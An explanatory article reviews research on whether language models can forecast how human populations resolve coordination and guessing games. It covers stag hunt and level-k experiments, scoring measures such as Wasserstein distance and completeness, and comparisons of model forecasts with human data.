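# Can language models predict how different human populations resolve strategic dilemmas?

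## What does it mean to predict how a population resolves a strategic dilemma?

A strategic dilemma is a choice whose best answer depends on what other people choose. Drivers face one when they pick a side of the road, and savers face one when they hear that their bank is in trouble and wonder how many others are withdrawing their money. Economists have studied such choices in the laboratory for decades, paying participants according to what they and the others choose, and the results differ from place to place. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human-written text, so researchers have begun to test whether they can forecast how a whole population will choose, and whether the forecasts change correctly from one country or group to the next.

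The tests use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices. A *game* is a situation with stated options and payoffs in which each person's result depends on what others choose. In the stag hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The payoffs below come from an experiment with high- and low-caste men in rural India (Brooks, Hoff and Pandey, 2018, *Cultural Impediments to Learning to Cooperate*). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the second is the partner's.

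| | Partner hunts hare | Partner hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt hare** | 1, 1 | 1, −3 |
| **Hunt stag** | −3, 1 | 4, 4 |

According to Brookings' *learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*, researchers presented the stag hunt to men as a choice between a larger and a smaller investment in a joint project. The larger investment paid well only if the other player also made it.

A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what a player expects the others to do. If the partner hunts hare, the best response is to hunt hare, which yields 1 rather than −3; if the partner hunts stag, it is to hunt stag, which yields 4 rather than 1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria without randomising: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare.

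A player is usually unsure what the partner will do. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 7*p* − 3, while hunting hare earns 1 for certain. Stag is the better choice once *p* exceeds 4/7, about 57%, so the decision depends on predicting what other people will do. *Let's Dance Together* makes the same point about a version in which the safe option pays $7 and the risky one pays $10 if all partners choose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option is worth choosing only if there is at least a 70% chance that all partners choose it. With two partners deciding independently, each must be about 84% likely to do so.

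### Why the payoffs do not settle the outcome

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the two best-known rules for choosing between two equilibria. One selects the *payoff dominant* equilibrium, which leaves everybody better off than the alternative. In the table above, that is stag. The other selects the *risk dominant* equilibrium, whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. That is hare, which earns 1 against such a partner, while stag earns 0.5 on average. The rules disagree, and mathematics alone can't determine which one people follow.

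Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested whether people follow either rule, using data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants and new experiments with students at Brown University. Neither rule reliably predicted what people chose. In the earlier data, among games where hare was risk dominant, some sessions ended with everyone hunting stag and others with no one hunting it. The *basin of attraction* of stag was a better predictor. This is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still worth choosing (3/7 in the table above). People hunt stag more often when the basin is larger, but the relationship is loose. Across games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share hunting stag after some practice ranged from 0% to 90%.

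In one of the new games, two stag hunters earned 90 points each and two hare hunters earned 60 each. If one player hunted stag and the other hare, the stag hunter got 10 and the hare hunter 25. Both of Harsanyi and Selten's rules pick stag here. Yet as participants gained experience, one session climbed above 90% stag while another, with the same payoffs and the same kind of student, fell below 20%. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain this, because a payment scheme designed to make players indifferent to risk left behaviour almost unchanged. The setting mattered more, as many more participants hunted stag when they played a single stag hunt per round instead of sixteen side by side.

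Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, point out that the behaviour of rational players is largely indeterminate when a game has two equilibria. In their experiment with 185 students in Rome, 52% of choices were for stag when students had unlimited time, compared with 63% when they had a ten-second limit. Cooperation was much higher in the one-shot stag hunts of *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, ranging from 77% to 99% depending on the payoffs.

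Payoffs and procedure account for some of that spread, but groups can also behave differently under identical rules. Earlier experiments had suggested that two people who play the stag hunt together repeatedly are almost certain to end up on the better equilibrium, but Brooks and colleagues found otherwise in India. The working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) reports that high-caste men reached it significantly less often than low-caste men. A forecaster could not predict this difference from the payoffs alone, and would also need to know what the people expect of one another and how they react when a partner lets them down.

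The forecaster also needs to know whether to predict a population's first choices or the convention it eventually settles into. In the Brown game just described, 63% of participants chose stag in the first round and 57% in the fifteenth. A forecast of 57% for the last round would have matched the average exactly but missed by more than thirty points in at least two of the four sessions. When people adjust to each other, small accidents early on can push similar groups to opposite outcomes, and a particular group's outcome can't be predicted from general knowledge of the population.

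The stag hunt is one of several games that recur in this research. All the games below except the last are *coordination games*, which have several equilibria and reward players only if their choices fit together.

- **Pure coordination.** Players want to match and do not care how, as with the side of the road. Here people often rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them.
- **Stag hunt.** Players agree on which equilibrium is best, but aiming for it is risky.
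- **Battle of the sexes.** Players want to match but disagree about where. In the version used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), one match pays 10 and 7, the other 7 and 10, and a mismatch pays nothing.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. There is only one equilibrium, mutual defection.

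People often depart from the single answer that theory gives for the prisoner's dilemma, so that answer isn't enough to predict how a population will play. The equilibrium of the one-shot game is zero cooperation, but a table of earlier findings in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) includes one such game in which 37% of human players cooperated.

### Playing, role-playing and forecasting

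Researchers use games to test language models in three ways. They can ask a model to *play*, making its own choice; to *role-play*, choosing as a person described in the prompt; or to *forecast*, stating how a population's choices will be distributed. The description used in role-play, with details like age, country and values, is called a *persona*. Only forecasting directly asks for a prediction about a population, but many published tests use playing or role-playing and treat the results as forecasts.

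When other researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, play the prisoner's dilemma just mentioned in 2023, it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for humans. This result measures how GPT-3.5 plays, but not how it would have answered if asked how often people cooperate. Teo attributes such gaps to a model reproducing worked solutions to famous games from its training data, whereas people choose through limited computation and rules of thumb. If that is right, we should expect a model's play to differ from human play, and we can infer little about its forecasts from the difference. But the explanation fits this result badly, because the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

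Good play also reveals little about forecasting because different forecasts can lead to the same choice. In the stag hunt above, stag is the best response whenever more than 57% of partners choose it. A model that expects 60% and a model that expects 95% both choose stag, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell them apart. Poor play does not necessarily mean poor forecasting either, because a model may estimate its opponent's behavior reasonably well and then make a move that does not follow from that estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for this kind of mismatch by reading the internal representations of three open models, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss 20B, as they choose their moves.

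The best evidence that models perform differently on the two tasks comes from *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models, some released as late as July 2026. Its human data for games come from MobLab, an online platform for economic experiments. In one test, the prompt tells the model that it is a player in an economics game, explains the rules and asks for a choice. The researchers repeat this many times and compare the distribution of answers with human first-round choices. They call this simulation, but under the definitions above the model is playing. In a separate test, they asked each model one question about the population and had it write out the whole distribution, which is forecasting. The table gives the average distance from the human distribution across single-round games. Zero would be a perfect match, and resampling the human data against themselves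 gives about 2.

| Model | Repeated choices | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The general-purpose models did very poorly when judged by their repeated choices, but much better when asked to describe how a population's choices would be distributed. Centaur-70B, which its developers trained further on records of psychology experiments, showed the reverse. Its repeated choices formed a fairly human distribution, but it was very poor at describing one. Across nine tasks, models' rankings on the two methods were only moderately correlated (0.51, where 1 would mean the same order).

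A model that matches people's choices well isn't necessarily good at beating them. Huang and colleagues also entered the models in recorded rounds of the guessing game, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 20 models at matching distributions across the whole benchmark, but it won only 12% of its sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1 each won 17%, the highest share of any model, while Centaur-70B won 4%.

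Role-playing looks more promising as a way to forecast. One could write a thousand personas in the proportions of a national census, have the model choose as each of them, and count the results. This works only if each detail in a persona changes the model's choices about as much as the same trait changes real people's choices. That condition was not met in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of a game in which players race to develop AI and may take an unsafe shortcut. The researchers measured the risk preferences of 341 people with a paid task before the game and found practically no relation to how often those people played unsafe (a correlation of −0.015). When the researchers put risk preferences into models' prompts, unsafe play was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher for the boldest persona than for the most cautious, depending on the model. They point out that the human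 score describes a person before play, while the persona is an instruction the model receives at every decision. A population simulated with such personas would greatly exaggerate how much risk preference affects play.

Even on a single task, results depend on how researchers collect the model's answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) lists three ways to get a distribution from a model. Researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each option as its next word, have it write a sequence of thirty sample answers, or ask it for percentages. The next-word probabilities tend to be much too concentrated on a few answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that asking for percentages worked best with the models of that time. A poor score may therefore reflect the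 method of asking as much as the model.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is by its error in the mean answer or, when there are two options, in the share of people choosing one. If 70% of a population hunts stag and the forecast is 60%, the error is 10 percentage points. To compare games with different scales, Huang and colleagues divide the error in the mean by the standard deviation of the human answers.

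A model can predict a population's mean choice correctly and still get the distribution of choices wrong. Suppose each person has 100 dollars, and half of the population gives nothing to a common fund while the other half gives everything. A model that predicts 50 dollars from each person gets the mean exactly right but is wrong about every individual. Two further scores detect this error.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the predicted answers to turn them into the real ones. In the example every prediction has to move 50 dollars, so the distance is 50. For answers on a number line, the formula is

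W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

where F(x) is the predicted share of answers at or below x and G(x) is the human share. With only two options, placed at 0 and 100, the distance is just the error in the share. That makes some published scores easy to decode. In a prisoner's dilemma among the *BehaviorBench* games, where the options are the cards Push and Pull, repeated choices by Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0 and those by GPT-5.6 Sol 43.0. Those are the scores two models would get by playing opposite cards every single time, against a human population that split 57 to 43. That is probably what happened.

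The *dispersion ratio* is the spread of a model's simulated answers divided by the spread of the human answers, so 1 is a match and 0 means the model always gave the same answer. Averaged over nine tasks in Huang and colleagues, the leading general-purpose models had ratios between 0.53 and 0.70, and Centaur-70B had 0.93. Claude Opus 5 had a ratio of only 0.53, but its error in predicting the mean human answer was the smallest of the models compared, at 0.26 standard deviations against Centaur's 0.38. Simulated surveys show the same loss of spread. When there are only two options, the spread depends only on the share choosing each one, and it is the same for a share of 70% as for 30%, so a forecast that gets the majority backwards can still have a ratio of 1.

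These scores don't show whether a model captures how populations differ, because they are computed on one pooled population. The MobLab players come from more than 50 countries, but *BehaviorBench* pools them in its game scores, which can hide differences between countries.

Suppose countries A and B have equal populations. In A, 70% of people choose the risky option, stag, and in B, 30% do. The pooled share is 50%, and the true difference is 40 percentage points. Here are four forecasts.

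| Forecast for A and B | Error in pooled share | Predicted difference | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 60% and 20% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 80 | 400 |
| 30% and 70% | 0 | −40 | 1,600 |

The forecast of 50% for both countries has no pooled error, even though it misses the whole difference between them. The forecasts that double or reverse the difference have no pooled error either. Only the forecast of 60% and 20% gets the pooled share wrong, by 10 points too low, although it gets the difference exactly right and comes closest to the truth in both countries.

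The last column shows how the two kinds of error combine. For two populations of equal size,

average squared error = (pooled error)² + (error in the difference ÷ 2)².

Predicting 50% for both populations gives 0 + 20² = 400, while predicting 60% and 20% gives 10² + 0 = 100. A study that reports only the pooled error leaves out the second term, which would reflect cultural differences.

This pattern appears in real studies. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer questions from a survey of social attitudes in the United States and from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of values that covers 63 countries in their data. The distributions that the models stated were mostly close to the human ones when pooled over respondents, but the models exaggerated differences between demographic groups two- to fourfold. This resembles the forecast of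 90% and 10%, which gets the total right but exaggerates the difference between countries. The study used survey answers rather than choices in games, and its models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two from Meta's Llama family) are weaker than the best of late 2026. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a good pooled fit as evidence about groups.

Getting the difference right is not always enough either. In the stag hunt from the start of this section, where the threshold is 57%, a player who relied on the forecast of 60% and 20% would choose well in both countries, playing stag in A and hare in B. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. The stag hunt in *Which Expectations to Follow* has an additional equilibrium in which players choose the risky option with probability 0.65, which makes its threshold 65%. With the same forecast, a player in that game would choose hare in country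 A, even though 70% of partners there choose stag and stag would be the better choice. A study should therefore report the level in each country as well as the difference between them.

### Baselines and human comparisons

An error of 10 points, or an accuracy of 59%, means little on its own. It should first be compared with the result of a simple method that uses no language model. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that takes a person's demographic details and returns the most common answer among similar real people. On the American survey, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated a distribution and the researchers took its most likely option, it matched individual respondents' answers 58.9% of the time, the same as the lookup table. When asked for a single answer on the World Values Survey, the model scored 23.6%, while the table scored 38.8%.

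A lookup table needs human data from the population in question, but a forecast would be most useful where no such data exist. In that case, the fair comparison is with a cruder baseline, such as the worldwide average applied to every country. In the two-country example, this baseline predicts 50% for both. It is a good baseline for claims about culture because it contains no information about either country, so any model that captures real differences should beat it.

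How much a model improves on its baseline depends on how much improvement is possible. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, sets out a measure called *completeness*, which she credits to Fudenberg and colleagues:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error).

A completeness of 0 means that the model does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that no forecast could do better with the same information. If we measure by squared error and assume that a perfect forecast is possible, the forecast of 60% and 20% has a completeness of (400 − 100) ÷ 400, or 0.75. The forecast of 90% and 10% scores 0, even though it distinguishes sharply between the two countries. The reversed forecast scores −3.

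The best achievable error is above zero because people in the same situation do not all act alike and experiments observe only some of them. If a study recruits 100 people from a country where 70% would choose stag, chance alone will typically move the observed share by four or five points, so even a forecast of exactly 70% would appear to miss. Huang and colleagues estimate this limit by drawing new samples from the human answers and measuring how far they fall from the original set. The best model on each task, judged by its repeated answers, was on average 4.6 times as far from the original set as these new samples were. The calculation assumes that people act independently. Where participants learn from one another, as in the Brown sessions that split between stag and hare, the outcome of any one session is much harder to predict than it would be with the same number of independent participants.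 Liang adds that the test should use data that played no part in fitting the model, which is difficult to ensure for language models because many of the classic experiments are in the text they learned from.

The other useful comparison is with human forecasters, since people also have to guess what others will do and an AI system would often be replacing their guesses. Meister and colleagues asked human annotators to estimate how members of various groups would answer opinion questions, and scored them alongside models on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The annotators averaged 0.250, and GPT-4, the best model in the comparison, averaged 0.204. The researchers did not treat this as a strong result, noting that people are notoriously bad at guessing their political opponents' opinions and that nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. GPT-4 is also long out of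 date, and the questions were about opinions, where no one's answer depends on anyone else's. The human comparison would be more informative for strategic choices, because a player's guess about others is part of what determines the choice. If everyone in a population mistakenly expects the others to hunt hare, they all hunt hare, which makes the expectation correct.

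## Can models predict how deeply people reason in guessing games?

In the stag hunt, a player's choice shows only whether they think their partner is likely enough to cooperate. A guess in the guessing game shows much more about what a player expects, because the target is a fraction *p* of the average and a good guess depends on the exact average the player expects. When *p* is 2/3, the target can't exceed 66.7 even if everyone picks 100, the highest number allowed, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If all players see this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium when players may pick any number. But 0 usually loses because most people stop reasoning long before they reach it, so winning requires predicting how far the others will reason.

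### How people guess

The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the best-known experiment on this game in 1995, with students playing in groups of 15 to 18. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, repeated it with language models and reported her results for comparison. The students' first guesses averaged 36.73 when *p* was 2/3 and 27.05 when it was 1/2. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. When they played again after seeing the results, their guesses moved towards 0 from round to round.

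Other groups guess lower. In 2008 Grosskopf and Nagel compared first-year students with people attending academic conferences. Two publications also ran the game as a contest for their readers, and *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) cites the results. All the means below are for *p* = 2/3.

| Players | Number playing together | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 15–18 | 36.73 |
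| First-year students | 18 | 29.31 |
| Conference audiences | 18 | 18.98 |
| First-year students | 2 | 35.57 |
| Conference audiences | 2 | 21.73 |
| Readers of *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 |
| Readers of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 |

These mean guesses span almost 18 points, yet studies of language models often treat 36.73 as the human guess. Even the two sets of students, who played by the same rule in groups of about the same size, differed by 7 points. Training also matters, since conference audiences guessed about 10 points lower than first-year students in groups of 18. The gap between Spanish and German readers is weak evidence about national culture, because a business newspaper and a science magazine attract different people. Guesses also depend on who the opponents are, and people may guess differently if they know that some opponents are AI systems.

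### Levels and steps of reasoning

Economists often explain these guesses with the *level-k* model. A level-0 player does not reason strategically and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks *p* times 50. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and multiplies by *p* again, so that

guess at level k = 50 × pᵏ.

For *p* = 2/3, the guesses at levels 0 to 3 are 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, and for *p* = 1/2 they are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.3. Kader and Lee (2025) say in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that most people are at levels 0, 1 and 2, and a few go straight to the equilibrium.

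The starting point of 50 is reasonable on average. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), participants' messages showed what they expected from a player who doesn't think strategically. The median was 50 in all three versions of the game, and the means ran from 52 to 58. But individual expectations varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 30 points, so it is hard to infer a person's level from one guess. For example, someone who starts at 75 and reasons two steps guesses 33.3, and so does someone who starts at 50 and reasons one step.

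Level-k players make an odd assumption, which is that everyone else reasons exactly one level below them. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, a player instead expects a mixture of all the shallower types. The number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the share of people taking *k* steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ ÷ k!

A player who takes *k* steps knows the relative sizes of all the groups below, but believes that nobody else reasons as far. Writing sⱼ for the guess of someone who takes *j* steps, with s₀ = 50, the player's own guess is

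sₖ = p × [f(0)s₀ + … + f(k−1)sₖ₋₁] ÷ [f(0) + … + f(k−1)].

Suppose that *p* is 2/3 and people take 1.5 steps on average. A two-step player then believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9. Further steps lower the guess only slightly, and never below 22.3.

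This formula predicts a population mean guess of 33.5 for *p* = 2/3 and 26.7 for *p* = 1/2. Nagel's students averaged 36.73 and 27.05. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) takes the value of 1.5 from earlier work on seven-player games with *p* of 0.7 and 0.9, not from Nagel's data. This one-parameter formula therefore comes close to both of Nagel's means, and a language model should be able to do at least as well.

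The two models also make different predictions about players who reason more deeply. In the level-k model, each further level moves a player's guess closer to 0, regardless of what the other players actually guess. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes many steps has an almost correct picture of the population and so guesses close to two-thirds of its true average, which is the winning number. A very low guess is a good one only if the opponents guess low too.

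### Five language models in sixteen versions of the game

Alekseenko and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. They used 16 scenarios from five human experiments, which differed in *p*, the number of players, whether the target depended on the average, median or maximum, and how the prompt described the opponents. Each model answered each scenario 50 times, for a total of 4,000 answers. These are the mean guesses in the four 18-player scenarios for which the researchers had exact human means. The last two columns use *p* = 2/3.

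| | Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | First-year students | Conference audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 27.05 | 36.73 | 29.31 | 18.98 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 | 26.10 | 20.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 | 23.74 | 21.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 | 20.56 | 15.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 | 23.32 | 7.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 | 15.94 | 0.72 |

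Nearly every mean guess from the models was lower than the corresponding human mean. But the models' guesses varied with the description of their opponents in the same directions as in the human experiments. All five models guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students. They also guessed lower against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, and higher against angry people than against calm ones.

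The size of the response varied widely between models. With *p* = 2/3, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.38 against high scorers on the reflection test and 24.92 against low scorers, while GPT-4o mini averaged 19.38 and 23.86. Sadness did not significantly change human guesses, but four of the five models guessed higher against sad opponents than against calm ones. All five guessed higher against the first-year students than against Nagel's students, although the first-years had guessed 7 points lower. The researchers' example of a first-year scenario describes the students as having no formal training in game theory. The models may have been reacting to that phrase, which would be sensible without data but gave the wrong answer here.

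With only two players, the lower guess always wins, because the target, two-thirds of the average, is always below the midpoint between the two guesses. Choosing 0 therefore can't lose. About 10% of the first-year students and 37% of the conference audiences chose it. None of the models' 500 answers in the two-player scenarios explained why 0 is safe. Llama 4 Maverick's guesses against conference audiences averaged 0.88, so it must have chosen 0 almost every time, but it apparently did so using the usual equilibrium argument for larger groups.

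Trencsenyi and colleagues ran the two-player game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and none of them ever chose 0. The researchers also had two of the models play as first-year students and as professors of game theory. GPT-4o averaged 14 as a student and 10.5 as a professor, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 28.9 and 25.2. Both differences are about 3.5 points, whereas the real groups were almost 14 points apart. (Trencsenyi and colleagues give the professionals' mean as 27.73 rather than 21.73, but the human gap is more than twice the models' on either figure.)

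### What a low guess implies about people

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. It is tempting to infer that models overrate people, but a guess below the human mean does not show this. Someone who knew that Nagel's students would average 36.73 should not guess 36.73. If the other *n* − 1 players average *m*, the guess that lands exactly on the target, counting its own effect on the average, is

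best guess = p(n − 1)m ÷ (n − p).

With 18 players and *p* = 2/3, the best guess is about 0.65 times the other players' mean guess, *m*. Against Nagel's students, that was 24.0. With *p* = 1/2, the best guess was 13.1. GPT-4o's average of 22.0 with *p* = 2/3 was close to the best guess, even though it was nearly 15 points below the human mean.

Running the formula backwards gives the average each model would have had to expect for its guess to be the best one.

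| | Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | First-year students | Conference audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual human mean** | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 33.7 | 39.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 31.4 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.1 | 4.3 | 24.4 | 1.1 |

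A model overrated people if its number was below the human mean and underrated them if its number was above it. Llama 4 Maverick overrated everyone by a lot. The two GPT models underrated people in three of the four scenarios. Overall, the models underrated people in nine of the twenty cases, so there was no general tendency to overrate them.

The researchers' own comparison still holds, because it is with what human players expect. The same formula, applied to the students' mean guesses, implies that they expected an average of about 56 in both of Nagel's versions. The students seem to have badly underestimated how deeply the others would reason, so a model's estimate can be higher than people's own and still be too low.

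By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best forecaster of the five, with an average error of about 5 points across the four scenarios. The cognitive hierarchy formula with τ fixed at 1.5 does almost as well, with an average error of 5.6 points. It is much closer than Claude on Nagel's students at *p* = 2/3 but much worse on conference audiences, because a fixed τ can't reflect that they reason further than students. Claude's small advantage comes from adjusting to who is playing. The actual gap between first-year students and conference audiences was 10 points. Claude's guesses imply a gap of 8 points, GPT-4o's imply 8.5, and Gemini's and Llama's each imply more than 23.

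This calculation assumes that the models were trying to win and that each guess followed from an expectation about the others. The first assumption is doubtful because the prompt combines an instruction to choose a number to play against the opponents with a statement that the model belongs to the same group and has the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. A model could have taken this as an instruction to role-play a typical student, or it could have simply played to win, and we can't tell from the answers which it did. GPT-4o's guess of 22.0 is a large error in the first case, where it should have guessed around 36.73, but a very small one in the second, where it should have guessed about 24.

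The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers rephrased it with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess at *p* = 2/3 rose from 22.2 to 33.5. The implied forecast rose from 34 to 51, which changed a slight overestimate of how deeply Nagel's students reasoned into a serious underestimate. A few synonyms probably didn't change the model's information about students.

Alekseenko and colleagues also ran Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In Nagel's game with *p* = 2/3, the average guess was 53.0 at 1 billion parameters, 38.7 at 3 billion, 42.5 at 8 billion, 34.1 at 70 billion and 17.7 at 405 billion. The results fit the researchers' interpretation that larger models reason further towards the equilibrium. But the 3-billion model came closest to the human mean, and it presumably does not understand students better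 than a model over a hundred times its size. A weak model can come close to the human average by guessing near the middle.

### One peak where people have several

Human guesses spread across several levels of reasoning, so even a model that predicted the mean perfectly would leave out most of what is known about them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models reproduce this spread, using six models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models are small by current standards, but Teo could run them on local hardware and change settings that commercial providers keep fixed. The human guesses form one cluster near 22 to 33, around levels 1 and 2, and a smaller one at about 50 and above. Each model instead concentrated its guesses at one or two points.

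The 32-billion model is an extreme case, answering 44.44 practically every time, at every setting. That number is 100 × (2/3)², so the model probably reasoned that nobody should guess above 66.7 and that, if everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 44.4. It then gave the highest number left instead of predicting the winning number. A level-k analysis would place this guess between levels 0 and 1, although the model had taken two correct steps of a different argument.

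Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, widened the spread of answers around the same peak. The model became less consistent, but it didn't resemble a population in which some people think one step ahead and others two. Teo came closer to the human spread by pooling answers from models with different sizes and settings. The relative spread was 0.109 for one configuration, 0.179 for the pool and 0.200 for people, so pooling raised the dispersion ratio from about 0.55 to 0.90. But a pool of different models can match the width of the human distribution without having the right share of answers at each point.

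In a related game, giving models personas made their answers no more diverse and no closer to human ones. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* by collecting the age, income, education, religion and other details of 143 Americans and putting them into the models' prompts. The result seems unsurprising, since two people of the same age and income can easily differ in how far they think ahead. Giving the models three worked examples strongly affected their answers, but mostly because they copied the numbers in the examples.

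### Why studies disagree about depth

Gao and colleagues use the *11–20 money request game*. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe and counts as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so each level corresponds to a different request. The typical choice among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, or level 3.

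The researchers ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The more advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20, except for GPT-3.5, whose answers were scattered over the whole range. By this measure, these models reasoned less deeply than people, whereas most models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study seemed to reason more deeply. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that models reasoned shallowly even in the guessing game, at levels 0 to 1, below the human results.

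Differences between models explain some of this disagreement. Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. They collected 100 answers from each model for each version of the guessing game and estimated the average number of steps, τ. They also used a two-person game in which the players have different multipliers and different ranges of allowed guesses.

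| | Guessing game, p = 2/3 | Guessing game, p = 1/2 | Guessing game, p = 4/3 | Two-person game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

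The reasoning models generally took more steps of reasoning than the standard ones, and o1-preview took more than people in all four columns. But the human figure of zero in the first column is unreliable. It implies that people don't reason at all and guess 50 on average, but Nagel's students averaged 36.73. A value of about 1.1, near the top of the uncertainty interval of 0 to 1.09, would produce the right mean. This method can therefore badly misjudge how many steps a group takes, even when the group's mean guess is known.

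Whether a model reasons more or less deeply than people depends at least as much on the game as on the model. In the 11–20 game, Kader and Lee's human participants took just over three steps of reasoning on average, while most of the models stayed at levels 0 and 1 or chose at random. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking seemed to match people. Even o1-preview, which reasoned more deeply than people everywhere in the table, reasoned less deeply than they did here. Studies that use different games will therefore seem to contradict each other even if they are all correct.

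Part of the reason may be how the games convert choices into levels of reasoning. In the guessing game, a model that gives the textbook equilibrium answer of 0 is scored as an extremely deep reasoner. In the equilibrium of the 11–20 game, players randomise, choosing 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Against such an opponent, every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. Asking for 17, for example, yields 17 plus a 15% chance of the bonus of 20. A player who fully understood the equilibrium could therefore ask for 20, the cautious choice, and be scored as someone who doesn't think strategically.

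Another reason is that some models misunderstood the rules. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes wrote that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Claude 3 Opus also justified high numbers as fairer to the other player. Language mattered too, as GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English.

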